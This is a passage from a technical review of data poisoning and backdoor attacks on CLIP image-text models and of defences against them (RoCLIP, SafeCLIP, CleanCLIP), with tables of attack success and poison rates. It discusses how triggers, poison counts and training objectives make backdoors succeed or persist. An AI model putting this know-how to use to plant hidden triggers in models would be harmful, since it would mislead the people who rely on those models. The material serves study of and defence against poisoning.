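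Further training may leave more of the original content in place. OpenAI's encoder already represented dogs and bicycles before it was poisoned, so a small shift towards banana text could change which prompt is closest while still letting a probe detect the dog. None of these papers reports the measurements needed to check this for a probe that resisted the patch: the similarity between each triggered image and its clean version, and between triggered images and real pictures of the target.

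Targeted poisoning may behave differently because it involves one photograph and no trigger. With only a few false pairs, the easiest way to fit them might be to give the photograph the features the encoder already uses for real basketballs. The photograph would then sit near both basketball prompts and basketball pictures, so both classifiers would mislabel it. A backdoor with hundreds of pairs is more likely to make the encoder learn a separate feature for the patch. This is a guess, and Carlini and Terzis do not report the measurements that would test it.

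### Retraining the encoder on correct labels

Supervised fine-tuning uses labelled pictures to update the image encoder as well as the classifier on top, whereas a probe trains only the classifier. Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned encoders this way for 10 epochs on 50,000 clean ImageNet pictures, 50 from each class.

| Trigger | Success rate before | Success rate after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
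|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.94% | 0% | 19.06% | 40.86% |
| Faint noise | 99.45% | 0% | 18.33% | 41.34% |
| Slight warp | 99.17% | 0% | 18.83% | 40.43% |
| Patch with correct captions | 83.58% | 0.17% | 19.33% | 41.42% |

The "before" figures use prompts, so the table alone doesn't show whether the new classifier or the changed encoder removed the backdoor. The probe replaced the prompts with a classifier trained on correct labels but left the encoder frozen. It was about as accurate as the fine-tuned model, at roughly 40 percent, yet the patch still succeeded on 89.81 percent of images. The new classifier therefore had only a small effect on the backdoor, and fine-tuning the encoder on correct labels removed it.

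The embeddings support this interpretation. For the faint noise trigger, the similarity between an image and its triggered version rose from about 0.19 to about 0.65 after fine-tuning. Triggered images also stopped forming a separate group.

Fine-tuning on just 5,000 pictures also reduced success rates to zero, but accuracy was only about 13 percent, below the 19 percent that the poisoned model reached with prompts. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the encoder may have forgotten much of what it learned in pretraining, including the backdoor. Forgetting is less of a concern with 50,000 pictures, since the model ended up more accurate than before.

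### One poisoned model, several uses

In *Beyond Native Success*, a 2026 audit, Xiang and colleagues reproduced five published attacks on OpenAI's ViT-B/32 model, froze each poisoned model and varied only how they used it. Some uses relied on the image embedding alone, some on the text embedding alone, and others on the similarity between the two.

In *BadEncoder* (2021), one of the five attacks, the attacker modifies the image encoder directly instead of poisoning its data. Two others share the name BadCLIP. One uses the optimized patch described above, and the other uses a prompt that the attacker trains along with the trigger.

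| Attack | Zero-shot classification | Classifier on image embeddings | Image-text retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Terzis's backdoor | 100% | 100% | 0.01% |
| BadEncoder | 99.98% | 99.96% | 0.01% |
| BadCLIP, optimized patch | 99.94% | 99.92% | 0.01% |
| BadCLIP, trained prompt | 9.73% | 100% | 0.10% |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 9.71% | Not applicable | 0.09% |

With ten classes, chance would give about 10 percent. The first three attacks carried over almost perfectly from prompts to a trained classifier. Three repeated runs of Carlini and Terzis's backdoor gave nearly identical results.

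The two BadCLIP attacks also show that the choice of prompt can matter. The version with a trained prompt did no better than chance with ordinary prompts, and in a separate test it worked only with both the attacker's prompt and the trigger. That is hard to reconcile with its 100 percent score in the image embeddings column, since a classifier that uses only images should not need a prompt.

ToxicTextCLIP's low figures are weak evidence of whether such attacks carry over to other tasks, because the attack performed poorly even in the task it was designed for. When the audit reproduced it, the attack brought its target into the top five results only 7.5 percent of the time in that task.

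The retrieval column is the hardest to interpret. Zero-shot classification and retrieval both rely on image-text similarity, so the kind of output can't explain why classification gives 100 percent and retrieval almost zero. If a triggered image is closest to the airplane prompt, searching for captions with that image should tend to find airplane captions too. The audit's retrieval test focuses on searches that start from text, so a trigger in an image may have had little chance to affect the results.

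Other results also suggest that retrieval is not generally safe from poisoning. *BadCLIP++* searched the COCO dataset with triggered images. With the optimized patch, the target was the first result 58.9 percent of the time, even after a defence had fine-tuned the model on clean data. With the ordinary patch, the rate was only 0.4 percent, but the defence may have removed that patch's effect. In the earlier experiment with sheep and aeroplanes, false pairs aimed at search results changed what a text query returned.

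Xiang and colleagues' own backdoor in the text encoder has the opposite pattern. Adding its trigger to a query raised the share of COCO searches with the target in first place by 52.5 percentage points. The backdoor had almost no effect on tasks that use only the image embedding. Such an attack corrupts the classifier's weights instead of the image's embedding, so a linear probe avoids it entirely.

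### How much depends on the prompts

For a model poisoned from the start of training, the best available figure comes from Bansal and colleagues' experiment, where the backdoor's success rate fell from 99.94 to 89.81 percent. By that measure, prompts account for about a tenth of the backdoor's success and the poisoned image encoder for the rest. But this figure comes from one model with 1,500 poisoned pairs. Carlini and Terzis mostly used fewer, and some backdoors that worked with prompts failed with their probes, so prompts may matter more when there are fewer poisoned pairs. There is no sign that targeted poisoning depends on prompts.

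When an attacker adds the poison during later training, the answer ranges from nearly everything to nothing, depending on the trigger and the test. An attacker who can edit the encoder directly can make both prompt-based classifiers and linear probes fail. In *Model Supply Chain Poisoning* (2024), such an attack succeeded against both on every test image from Caltech 101, a set of pictures of everyday objects.

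A user could avoid prompts with only a few labels. Radford and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP was about as accurate, on average, as a linear classifier trained on four labelled pictures per class. They also tried combining the two by penalizing the trained classifier for moving away from the prompts' weights. The best penalty was often so strong that the result was essentially the zero-shot classifier, which would keep any weakness the prompts had.

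## What happens when the training objective is changed

Several research groups have tried to protect CLIP by changing how it trains. Their defences also help test what makes CLIP easy to poison, because if an attack stops working when one part of training changes, it probably depended on that part. Unlike the supervised fine-tuning described above, these defences need no labels, so they stay fairly close to ordinary CLIP training.

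### Swapping the caption

RoCLIP, the defence in *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, keeps a pool of recent caption embeddings 2 percent the size of the dataset. In every third epoch, it pairs each image with the pool caption whose embedding is nearest to the image's, instead of with the image's own caption. The loss is still contrastive in every epoch, with in-batch negatives. RoCLIP also crops, blurs and recolours images at random, and replaces, swaps or deletes words in captions.

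A clean image usually loses little from the swap, because a large pool of captions contains one similar to its own. A poisoned image should lose its link to the attacker's label. In a test that paired a photograph of a deer with 15 captions about trucks, most clean images got a new caption from the same category as their old one, while the deer mostly got captions about things other than trucks.

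The main test used one million image-caption pairs from Conceptual Captions and included attacks on 16 photographs, each with 50 false captions. The attack succeeded on 15 of the photographs with ordinary training and on two with RoCLIP. The success rate of a backdoor planted with 150 patched images fell from 78 percent with ordinary training to zero with RoCLIP.

RoCLIP changes two things at once, the pairing and the random alterations. A smaller experiment with 100,000 pairs separates them:

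| Training | Targeted poisoning | Backdoor | CIFAR-10 linear probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 75% | 42.3% | 62.1% |
| Random alterations only | 12.5% | 0.33% | 72.9% |
| Caption pool only | 0% | 0.67% | 60.1% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 67.1% |

The pool works without the alterations, so swapping captions in some epochs is enough to stop these attacks. But the alterations are also mostly effective without the pool, even though every image keeps its own caption. Random crops may often cut off a patch in the corner of an image, and deleting words sometimes removes the attacker's label from the caption. These attacks were weak, with only 15 targeted pairs and 90 patched images, and the alterations might be less effective against more poison.

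### Why poisoned pairs might lag behind

RoCLIP relies on the poisoned image not yet being close to the attacker's captions when the first swap happens. The paper's reason is the gradient argument mentioned earlier, which a formula can make more precise. Write $g_i$ for the gradient of pair i's loss, the direction in which changing the model's weights would raise that loss fastest. Training moves the weights the opposite way, by a small step size $\eta$ times the sum of the gradients. To a first approximation, the loss on pair j then changes by

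$$\Delta \ell_j \approx -\eta\sum_i \langle g_i, g_j\rangle$$

The loss on pair j therefore falls because of its own gradient and every other gradient that points in a similar direction. Training on correctly captioned dog photographs makes the loss on other such photographs fall faster, but training on correctly captioned photographs of dogs or basketballs does little to lower the loss on a dog photograph with a basketball caption.

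That argument leaves out how poisoned pairs reinforce each other. They share a photograph or a patch, and their captions name the same thing, so their gradients should be closely aligned. Suppose every gradient has length 1, and the inner product of two gradients is 0.1 for correct dog pairs and 0.9 for poisoned pairs. With 1,000 dog pairs, the sum in the formula is about 101 for each pair. For each poisoned pair, it is about 45 with 50 poisoned pairs and about 900 with 1,000. On these made-up numbers, poisoned pairs would lag behind the clean data in a small attack but overtake it in a large one.

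Measurements in the paper's appendix show the same pattern. After one epoch of ordinary training, the researchers set a similarity threshold that would catch a given share of the poisoned pairs while discarding only part of the data, then counted the clean pairs that fell below it.

| Poison rate | Clean pairs lost when discarding 75% of the poison | Clean pairs lost when discarding 95% of the poison |
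|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | 15.7% | 38.1% |
| 0.01% | 44.3% | 87.7% |
| 0.1% | 98.3% | 99.55% |
| 0.5% | 95.8% | 97.1% |

If poisoned and clean pairs had the same distribution of similarities, a similarity cutoff that discarded 75 percent of the poisoned pairs would also discard 75 percent of the clean ones. At the lowest poisoning rate, the poisoned pairs have clearly lower similarities than the clean pairs. At a rate of 0.1 percent, they have higher similarities, and the best-matched quarter of them score above about 98 percent of the clean pairs.

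Filtering after one epoch did not stop the attack, even at the lowest rate. It removed 85 percent of the poisoned pairs, leaving seven or eight false captions per photograph, and more than half of the attacks still succeeded after training on the remaining data.

### Training the encoders apart before matching them

Yang and colleagues designed a second defence, SafeCLIP, to keep poisoned pairs out from the beginning. For the first five epochs, it trains the image encoder only on images and the text encoder only on captions, using a contrastive loss within each kind of data. During this warm-up, a false caption has no effect on how the model encodes its image. The image encoder can group the dog photograph with other dog photographs, and the text encoder can group the basketball captions with other basketball captions.

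SafeCLIP then applies the ordinary CLIP loss to every pair once, at a hundredth of the usual learning rate, to bring images and captions into rough correspondence. It then fits two bell curves to the image-caption similarities of all the pairs, and puts a pair in the "safe" set if it has more than a 90 percent probability of belonging to the curve with the higher average. From then on, SafeCLIP applies the CLIP loss only to safe pairs and continues to train on the images and captions of the remaining pairs separately. After each epoch, it measures the similarities again and enlarges the safe set by 1 percent of the dataset.

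On one million pairs, SafeCLIP started with about 11 percent of the data in the safe set, where the poison rate was 0.000375 percent instead of 0.05 percent. The success rate of targeted poisoning fell from 93.75 percent to zero, and that of the patch backdoor fell from 100 percent to zero. SafeCLIP was least effective against a faint overlay on the smaller Visual Genome dataset, where the success rate fell from 90.3 to 5 percent. At a poison rate of 0.5 percent, SafeCLIP could no longer separate most of the poisoned pairs after the warm-up.

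They also removed or changed individual steps. With one epoch of separate training instead of five, the share of poisoned pairs that entered the safe set rose from 0.09 to 1 percent. Without the gentle CLIP pass, the share was 12.28 percent, because image and caption embeddings were then barely related. Without continued separate training on the images and captions outside the safe set, targeted poisoning succeeded 12.5 percent of the time by the end of training.

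### What the defences cost

Yang and colleagues compared the zero-shot accuracy of ordinary CLIP, SafeCLIP and RoCLIP after training on all of Conceptual Captions. Averaged over ten test datasets, SafeCLIP scored 0.9 percentage points above CLIP, and RoCLIP scored 9.7 points below it. On ImageNet, CLIP scored 19.4 percent, SafeCLIP 18.2 and RoCLIP 5.8.

RoCLIP did much less harm to accuracy in its own paper, where ImageNet zero-shot accuracy fell from 9.6 to 6.6 percent and linear probe accuracy rose from 22.2 to 24.1 percent. The difference is at least partly due to the settings Yang and colleagues used. They swapped captions every second epoch, to withstand more poison, and trained RoCLIP for half as many epochs as the other models. Swapping that often also lowered accuracy in the RoCLIP paper, where zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 34.9 percent without a defence, 30.1 percent with a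 swap every third epoch and 21.3 percent with a swap every second epoch.

This loss suggests that an image's original caption carries information that the nearest caption from the pool lacks. A developer who stops relying on the given pairs gives up some of what makes CLIP useful.

### How fast does the model learn a false pair?

The RoCLIP and SafeCLIP papers have the same three authors but seem to disagree about how quickly poisoning works. The SafeCLIP paper says the attack can succeed after the model trains on the poisoned pairs just once. The RoCLIP paper says poisoned pairs align slowly at first, and the model has to train on them consistently for the attack to work.

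Neither paper tests the one-exposure claim directly. The SafeCLIP paper's evidence is that the similarities of poisoned and clean pairs overlap after one epoch at a poison rate of 0.01 percent. The paper does not report how often the attack worked at that point. One epoch can also expose the model to the target many times. In a dataset of a million pairs, 0.01 percent is 100 pairs, and if they all show the same photograph, the model trains on it 100 times.

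The RoCLIP and SafeCLIP papers hardly conflict on similarity. RoCLIP's evidence for a slow start comes mainly from small numbers of poisoned pairs, and its appendix also reports substantial overlap after one epoch at 0.01 percent. The strongest sign of fast learning comes from SafeCLIP's ablations, where a second pass with the CLIP loss, still at a hundredth of the usual learning rate, raised the share of poisoned pairs in the safe set from 0.09 percent to about 7 percent.

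RoCLIP's success is evidence that brief exposure to false captions is not enough to change the model permanently. RoCLIP swapped the captions every third epoch, so the model still trained on the false ones in 16 of its 24 epochs, yet 14 of the 16 attacks failed. If brief exposure were enough, nearly all of them should have worked.

The two findings are consistent if the model both learns and loses a false pair quickly. An epoch with swapped captions would then pull the photograph towards a different caption, undoing some of the effect of the previous two epochs. If epochs are numbered from one, as in the paper's pseudocode, the 24th was a swapping epoch, so the attack was tested right after a swap. Longer training seems to favour the attacker, as Yang and colleagues limited RoCLIP to 24 epochs because more would significantly raise the attack's success rate. Nobody has published a test that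 measures attack success after each epoch of ordinary training, then continues training without the poison to see how long the effect lasts.

### Matching patches to words

*Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* presents a later method that also gives images new captions from a pool, but compares images and captions in more detail. RoCLIP uses one vector for the whole image and one for the whole caption, while the later method uses a vector for each region of the image and each token (a word or part of a word) in the caption.

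It treats the comparison as a transport problem. Imagine spreading one unit of sand evenly over the image regions and moving it so that it ends up evenly spread over the tokens. Moving sand from region u to token v costs $C_{uv}$, which is 1 minus their similarity. If $T_{uv}$ is the amount moved, the cheapest plan costs

$$\min_{T}\sum_{u,v} T_{uv}\,C_{uv}$$

A low total means that the parts of the image and caption match well, so the method gives each image the caption with the lowest total. An added term makes the total faster to calculate. Further losses bring matching regions and tokens closer together and strengthen relationships within each image and each caption.

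When models were trained on one million image-text pairs, targeted poisoning succeeded on 93.75 percent of photographs with ordinary CLIP, 56.25 percent with RoCLIP, 6.25 percent with SafeCLIP and none with the new method. These figures are hard to compare with earlier ones because the paper gives the poison rate as both 0.05 percent and 0.5 percent.

When the researchers kept the extra losses but went back to comparing whole images with whole captions, the attack's success rate rose from zero to only 12.5 percent, far below the 56.25 percent for RoCLIP. RoCLIP also compares whole embeddings, so much of the advantage over it must come from something other than the detailed matching, perhaps the extra losses together or other training settings.

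The method's average zero-shot accuracy was 13.1 percent, compared with 10.4 percent for ordinary CLIP. But the accuracies listed for CLIP and RoCLIP are identical to those in the RoCLIP paper, which used a different batch size and fewer epochs. Some of the gain may therefore come from the different training settings.

### Adding losses within images and within captions

SafeCLIP trains the image and text encoders separately before it matches any pairs. CleanCLIP, a defence by Bansal and colleagues, uses similar losses after a model has been poisoned. They fine-tuned a poisoned model on 100,000 clean pairs, with the usual CLIP loss plus a within-modality loss for each encoder. This added loss pulls an image towards an altered copy of itself and away from other images, and does the same for captions. They also tried adding the within-modality loss from the start of training, on the poisoned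 data. The table gives backdoor success rates.

| Training | Patch | Faint noise | Slight warp | Patch with correct captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data, CLIP loss | 99.94% | 99.45% | 99.17% | 83.58% |
| Poisoned data, CLIP and within-modality losses | 90.72% | 99.16% | 88.42% | 0.01% |
| Then clean data, CLIP loss | 99.8% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 70.12% |
| Then clean data, within-modality losses | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.02% | 0.9% |
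| Then clean data, both (CleanCLIP) | 10.46% | 9.8% | 0.1% | 11.08% |

The last three rows start from the model in the first row. More training with the CLIP loss on clean pairs barely weakened the backdoor, presumably because clean images don't contain the trigger. Training with only the within-modality losses removed the backdoor but lowered zero-shot accuracy from about 19 percent to about 13. Combining these losses with the CLIP loss kept accuracy at about 18 percent or higher.

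CleanCLIP repaired the image encoder itself. With the faint noise trigger, the similarity between an image and its triggered copy rose to about 0.72, close to a clean model's 0.80. The patch trigger's success rate against a linear probe fell from 89.81 to 3.73 percent. *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Hossain, Sajeeda and colleagues, 2025) kept CleanCLIP's fine-tuning settings but chose clean pairs based on which labels the backdoor seemed to affect.

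On poisoned data, the same losses did little against false captions. They did stop the attack that used correct captions, perhaps because those images really showed bananas, so the model could match them to their captions without using the patch. When the caption is false, the patch is the only thing in the image that predicts the text.

### A backdoor that is harder to remove

Many developers add within-modality losses because they improve accuracy. In *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-training Objective*, Verma, Bhatt and colleagues (2023) found that these losses can make a poisoned model harder to clean later. They trained models with and without the added losses on datasets in which 0.05 percent of the pairs were poisoned. Attacks using the patch succeeded more than 99 percent of the time on every model. The researchers then ran CleanCLIP with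 many learning rates and kept the most accurate version whose attack success rate was at most 5 percent.

| Dataset | Pretraining loss | Accuracy before cleaning | Accuracy after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million pairs | CLIP | 16.00% | 16.49% |
| 3 million pairs | CLIP and within-modality | 17.04% | 14.16% |
| 6 million pairs | CLIP | 23.76% | 24.04% |
| 6 million pairs | CLIP and within-modality | 23.86% | 13.05% |

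Cleaning did not reduce the ordinary models' accuracy, but it cut the accuracy of the larger model trained with added losses by almost half. The difference was smaller but in the same direction when the researchers poisoned OpenAI's released CLIP through further training, or used a Vision Transformer. It also remained with longer fine-tuning and with twice as much clean data.

One possible explanation is that CleanCLIP has little left to change in a model that already trained with the same losses. Verma and colleagues tested this by adding a third loss, which taught the image encoder to sort images into 1,000 groups. The backdoor remained, so they concluded that the combined objective makes the model learn it more strongly. That is plausible, but the models with the added losses also trained with batches of 128 instead of 256, so they went through twice as many weight updates on the poisoned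 data.

An attack that is harder to remove is not necessarily more likely to succeed. Yang and colleagues write that CleanCLIP's losses can increase attack success when applied to poisoned data, and they cite the RoCLIP paper, but the results in that paper show no increase. The success rate of targeted poisoning fell from 75 to 25 percent, and that of the backdoor attack stayed at 49 percent.

### Why the order matters

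Training with within-modality losses before image-caption matching begins can protect a model, because the encoders learn to group similar images together and similar captions together without influence from the false pairing. The poisoned photograph is then far from its false caption when matching starts, and SafeCLIP can detect the mismatch before the CLIP loss reduces it.

That opportunity disappears when both kinds of loss apply from the first step. The false captions are already pulling patched images towards the attacker's label while the image loss teaches the encoder to recognise two versions of the same picture. The patch also helps the encoder with that task, because few other images in the batch have one. Yang and colleagues suggest that the within-modality losses gather the patched images into one group and the false captions into another, and that the CLIP loss can then easily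 join the two groups.

SafeCLIP guards against a similar risk during its warm-up. It matches each image to its nearest neighbour in a random pool, rather than to an altered copy of itself, because the pool is unlikely to contain the same patch or photograph. When Yang and colleagues removed this step, targeted poisoning succeeded on 12.5 to 25 percent of photographs, depending on the dataset, compared with none when they kept it.

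### Does the attack depend on accepting every pair?

RoCLIP, SafeCLIP and the optimal transport method all keep a contrastive loss with in-batch negatives, but they stop treating every supplied caption as the correct match for its image. Each nearly eliminates the attacks in its own tests. Adding more contrastive losses while still accepting every pair did little against backdoors with false captions. These results are good evidence that a contrastive loss alone is not enough for the attack to work, and that the false pair must also be treated as a correct match for much of the training.

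The clearest support comes from the RoCLIP experiment that used the caption pool without random alterations, because it changed only the pairing, and only in some epochs. However, it involved one small dataset and few poisoned pairs. The other comparisons are less clear. SafeCLIP changes the order of training, alters images and captions, and withholds most pairs from the CLIP loss at first, so it works partly as a data filter. A filter that removes the poison would protect almost any model, whatever its loss function. RoCLIP's result with random alterations also shows that a model trained on every pair can still resist a weak attack.

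The tests of RoCLIP, SafeCLIP and the optimal transport method used at most three million pairs, so these defences remain untested at the scale of CLIP's original training. CleanCLIP lowered the success rate of a backdoor in OpenAI's released CLIP from 94.6 to 17 percent, but that backdoor came from later training. More importantly, none of the experiments kept the false captions and replaced the contrastive loss with a different kind of objective, so they can show that the attack needs the false pairing, but not that a contrastive loss makes that pairing more dangerous than another loss would.

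## Comparison with supervised labels

CLIP's reputation for being unusually easy to poison rests largely on a comparison of poison rates. Carlini and Terzis write that earlier backdoor attacks had to poison about 1 percent of the training data on average, while attacks on CLIP need only 0.01 percent for a backdoor and 0.0001 percent for targeted poisoning. They give a figure of 0.1 percent for semi-supervised learning, in which a model trains on a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones.

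The attackers behind both baselines could not choose labels, but an attacker who poisons CLIP writes the captions. Attackers who can choose an ordinary classifier's labels have succeeded with about as few examples as attackers of CLIP.

### Where the 1 percent comes from

Carlini and Terzis cite two papers for the 1 percent figure, but neither used that rate in its main experiments. The first, *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018), describes an attack meant to make a supervised classifier mislabel one photograph, such as calling a particular aeroplane a frog. The attacker can add pictures to the training set, but an honest expert labels them, so a picture is labelled "frog" only if it looks like one.

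The attacker therefore starts from a frog picture $b$ and alters it slightly, so that the network confuses it with the aeroplane picture $t$. The poisoned picture is

$$p=\arg\min_x\;\|f(x)-f(t)\|^2+\beta\,\|x-b\|^2$$

Here $f(x)$ is the list of features that the network computes just before its last layer. The first term brings the poison's features close to the aeroplane's, the second keeps the poison's pixels close to the frog's, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. The expert labels the poisoned image "frog". Training on it should then make the network more likely to classify images with similar features, including the aeroplane, as "frog".

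When the researchers trained only the network's last layer, one such picture among about 1,800 was enough in all 1,099 trials, each with a different target. When they trained every layer, a single poison failed because training changed the network's features until the altered frog was again grouped with ordinary frogs. They then used 50 poisons, each with a faint overlay of the target photograph, and made the network label a bird as a dog about 60 percent of the time. Those poisons made up 0.1 percent of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, and the network had already been trained on clean data. *MetaPoison* (2020) reports the first successful attack using correctly labeled poisons against networks trained from scratch.

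In the other cited paper, *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021) poisoned models that learn from images without labels, including the contrastive method MoCo v2, rather than supervised models. They put a patch on half the pictures of one class, about 650 images or 0.5 percent of the dataset. With Rottweilers as the target, the patch made a classifier built on MoCo v2 label 458 of roughly 5,000 test images as Rottweilers, compared with 25 for a clean model. For BYOL, which trains without negative pairs, the count was 966. Part of this baseline comes from contrastive training, so it can't show that contrastive training is easier to poison than supervised training.

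The 1 percent figure was also a convention. Carlini (2021) notes in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* that researchers had used it as the attacker's budget for more than ten years. An attack may need much less poison than the conventional budget allows.

### Getting a model to write the false label itself

The 0.1 percent figure also comes from Carlini's paper. In semi-supervised training, the model predicts labels for the unlabelled images and then trains on those predictions. The attacker can add only unlabelled images, so the attack has to make the model predict the wrong label for the target.

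The attacker picks a correctly labelled picture $x'$ from the desired class and adds a series of blends between it and the target $x^*$:

$$x_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,x'+\alpha\,x^*$$

When $\alpha$ is close to 0, the blend looks almost the same as the labelled picture, so the model gives it the same label. Training on that guess makes the model more likely to give the next blend that label, and the label spreads along the series until it reaches the target. Most of the poison is used to spread the label from the labelled picture to the target.

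A CLIP attacker can write the false caption directly. Carlini notes that an attacker can similarly supply a false label in supervised learning, and a deep network that can memorise its training set will learn it. A person checking the data could easily spot such an example, so researchers developed clean-label attacks.

### A rate also depends on the size of the dataset

Part of the gap in poison rates comes from dataset size. Shafahi and colleagues used 50 poisons among 50,000 images, and Carlini and Terzis used three among 3 million. The rates differ by a factor of 1,000, but the counts differ by a factor of only about 17. For backdoors, Saha and colleagues poisoned 650 images, about twice the 300 that Carlini and Terzis used, although the rate was 50 times as high.

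Carlini and Terzis's scaling test, described earlier, suggests that it is better to compare counts of poisoned examples than poison rates. If they had stopped at their smallest dataset, of 50,000 pairs, the same 300 poisoned pairs would have made up 0.6 percent of the data, close to the baseline.

They also argue that an attacker would have to modify a million images in CLIP's dataset to match the poisoning rates of earlier supervised attacks. This assumes that the number of images needed grows in proportion to the dataset, which their test gives reason to doubt.

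### When the attacker sets the labels

A fairer comparison uses dirty-label attacks on supervised models. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) attacked face recognition models trained on about 600,000 images of 1,283 people, taken from YouTube videos. They made five copies of one person's photograph, added faint random noise to each and labelled them all as somebody else. These copies made up 0.0008 percent of the training data. In all ten runs, a model trained from scratch gave the false name to the original photograph and to 20 new noisy copies.

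This attack closely resembles targeted poisoning of CLIP, where the attacker also repeats one photograph with false text. Chen and colleagues used a stricter test in one way, because they counted a success only if the model gave the false name a probability above 0.85, whereas an attack on CLIP succeeds if the model ranks the false label first.

Their backdoor used a picture of purple sunglasses as the trigger. With 57 poisoned faces, or 0.0095 percent of the data, it succeeded about 90 percent of the time. Carlini and Terzis's attack on CLIP poisoned almost the same share of the data, 0.01 percent, but it used about five times as many poisoned examples and succeeded about 50 percent of the time.

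The face recognition model may have trained on the poison more often than these rates suggest, because each epoch drew 90 images of every person, however many were available. If the person whose name the attacker used had 100 real images, the five false ones would have been drawn about four times per epoch among 115,470 images, a rate of nearly 0.004 percent. For a person with the average number of images, about 470, they would have been drawn about once, keeping the rate at about 0.0008 percent.

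An attacker who sets the labels can still fail with so few images. When Chen and colleagues made the glasses faint in the training pictures, 57 poisoned faces gave a success rate of over 90 percent with purple sunglasses, but only 7.25 percent with large black-framed glasses. With 577 poisoned faces, every pattern they tried passed 90 percent.

Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, found similar variation, with success depending heavily on the trigger and the network. They falsified labels in about 2 percent of a dataset of 4,242 flower photographs, fewer than 100 images, and also tested CIFAR-10. They describe success rates above 60 percent as alarming, so 2 percent of the data was not always enough for a reliable backdoor.

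### Two images per class

In *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023), the attacker can choose any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes as the target at the time of use. Each class has its own trigger, a grid of 30 black or white squares. The grids are based on features from another trained classifier, so similar classes have similar grids. Each square shows whether the class is above or below average on one feature, so the poisoned model can learn this code instead of 1,000 unrelated patterns.

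With 2,000 poisoned images, two for each class, the attack succeeded 80.1 percent of the time on average. The poisoned images made up 0.16 percent of the dataset, or 0.00016 percent per class.

The low figure per class depends on poison in the other classes. Schneider and colleagues poisoned one image in each of 100 classes, and success on those classes rose from almost nothing to over 70 percent as they added poison to the other 900. When they used an unrelated random grid for each class, 2,000 poisoned images gave a success rate of 0.1 percent, and it took 8,000, or eight per class, to reach 100 percent. The trigger also mattered, since blending the code faintly over the whole picture gave a success rate of 0.4 percent with 2,000 images and 74.9 percent with 5,000.

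The paper also suggests that most poisoning attacks need more than 0.1 percent of the data to reach a single class. It cites Chen and colleagues as an example, but their sunglasses backdoor needed only about 0.01 percent.

### Comparing like with like

The table groups the experiments by whether the attacker could choose the label or caption.

| Experiment | Type of training | Attacker chooses label or caption | Poisoned examples | Poison rate | Success rate |
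|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues, one image | Supervised | No | 50 | 0.1% | about 60% |
| Saha and colleagues, patch | Image-only contrastive (MoCo v2) | No | about 650 | 0.5% | about 9% |
| Chen and colleagues, one image | Supervised | Yes | 5 | 0.0008% | 100% |
| Chen and colleagues, sunglasses | Supervised | Yes | 57 | 0.0095% | about 90% |
| Carlini and Terzis, one image | Image-text contrastive | Yes | 3 | 0.0001% | 40% |
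| Carlini and Terzis, patch | Image-text contrastive | Yes | 300 | 0.01% | about 50% |

The 9 percent figure is for Rottweilers only, and a later reproduction of that attack reached about 50 percent. The CLIP backdoor figure is probably low too, since other groups came close to 100 percent with a similar amount of poison.

Whether the attacker can choose the label makes a large difference in both supervised and CLIP training. In CLIP, the clean-label backdoor described earlier used about seven times as many poisoned pairs as the one with false captions. When attackers can choose the label or caption, CLIP is not clearly the easier target, because the supervised attacks used similar numbers of examples and worked at least as well.

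The datasets limit this comparison, however. The face pictures were aligned, so the eyes and the sunglasses were always in about the same place. A supervised model might learn such a trigger more easily than a small patch on varied web photographs.

### Cross-entropy has negatives too

In-batch negatives can push a poisoned image away from captions that describe it correctly, but ordinary supervised training has a similar effect with labels, so this probably doesn't explain CLIP's weakness to poisoning.

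A supervised classifier stores one vector $w_k$ for each class. If $h$ is the list of features it computes for an image, then, leaving out the bias terms, it gives class k the probability

$$s_k=\frac{\exp(\langle w_k,h\rangle)}{\sum_m\exp(\langle w_m,h\rangle)}$$

The cross-entropy loss for an image with label $y$ is $-\log s_y$. Training moves the features in the direction

$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h}=(1-s_y)\,w_y-\sum_{k\neq y}s_k\,w_k$$

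This has the same form as the image half of the InfoNCE step, with class vectors in place of caption embeddings. The first term pulls the image towards its given label, and the second pushes it away from every other class in proportion to that class's probability. CLIP also divides by a temperature and rescales its vectors to length 1.

The main difference is that CLIP's sum includes only the wrong captions that happen to be in the batch, while cross-entropy's sum includes every wrong class at every step. So if an attacker labels a cat photograph "banana" in a supervised dataset, the cat class is always one of the negatives.

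If the classifier gives that photograph a 90 percent probability of being a cat and a 0.01 percent probability of being a banana, the step pulls the photograph towards the banana vector with a weight of 0.9999 and pushes it away from the cat vector with a weight of 0.9. In the earlier CLIP example, with a temperature of 0.07 and a batch of 1,024, a cat caption had a share of 3.4 percent. If one caption in 10,000 mentions a cat, about one batch in ten contains one, so the average push from cat captions is about 0.003.

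The supervised push is weaker early in training, when a classifier with 1,000 classes gives each one a probability of about 0.001 and so hardly pushes the photograph away from "cat". Correctly labelled cat photographs also counteract the change, because they train the same weights. Correctly captioned ones do the same in CLIP, so a push away from the true class does not explain why CLIP would be easier to poison.

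The conflict described earlier between a false banana caption and correct ones in the same batch also doesn't arise with supervised labels. The poisoned cat image and the real banana images all have the label "banana", so they don't compete in this way, and neither do two poisoned images with that label.

### What a low loss guarantees

A false label also leads to a wrong answer more directly than a false caption does, which is why Carlini and Terzis consider contrastive models harder to poison in this respect.

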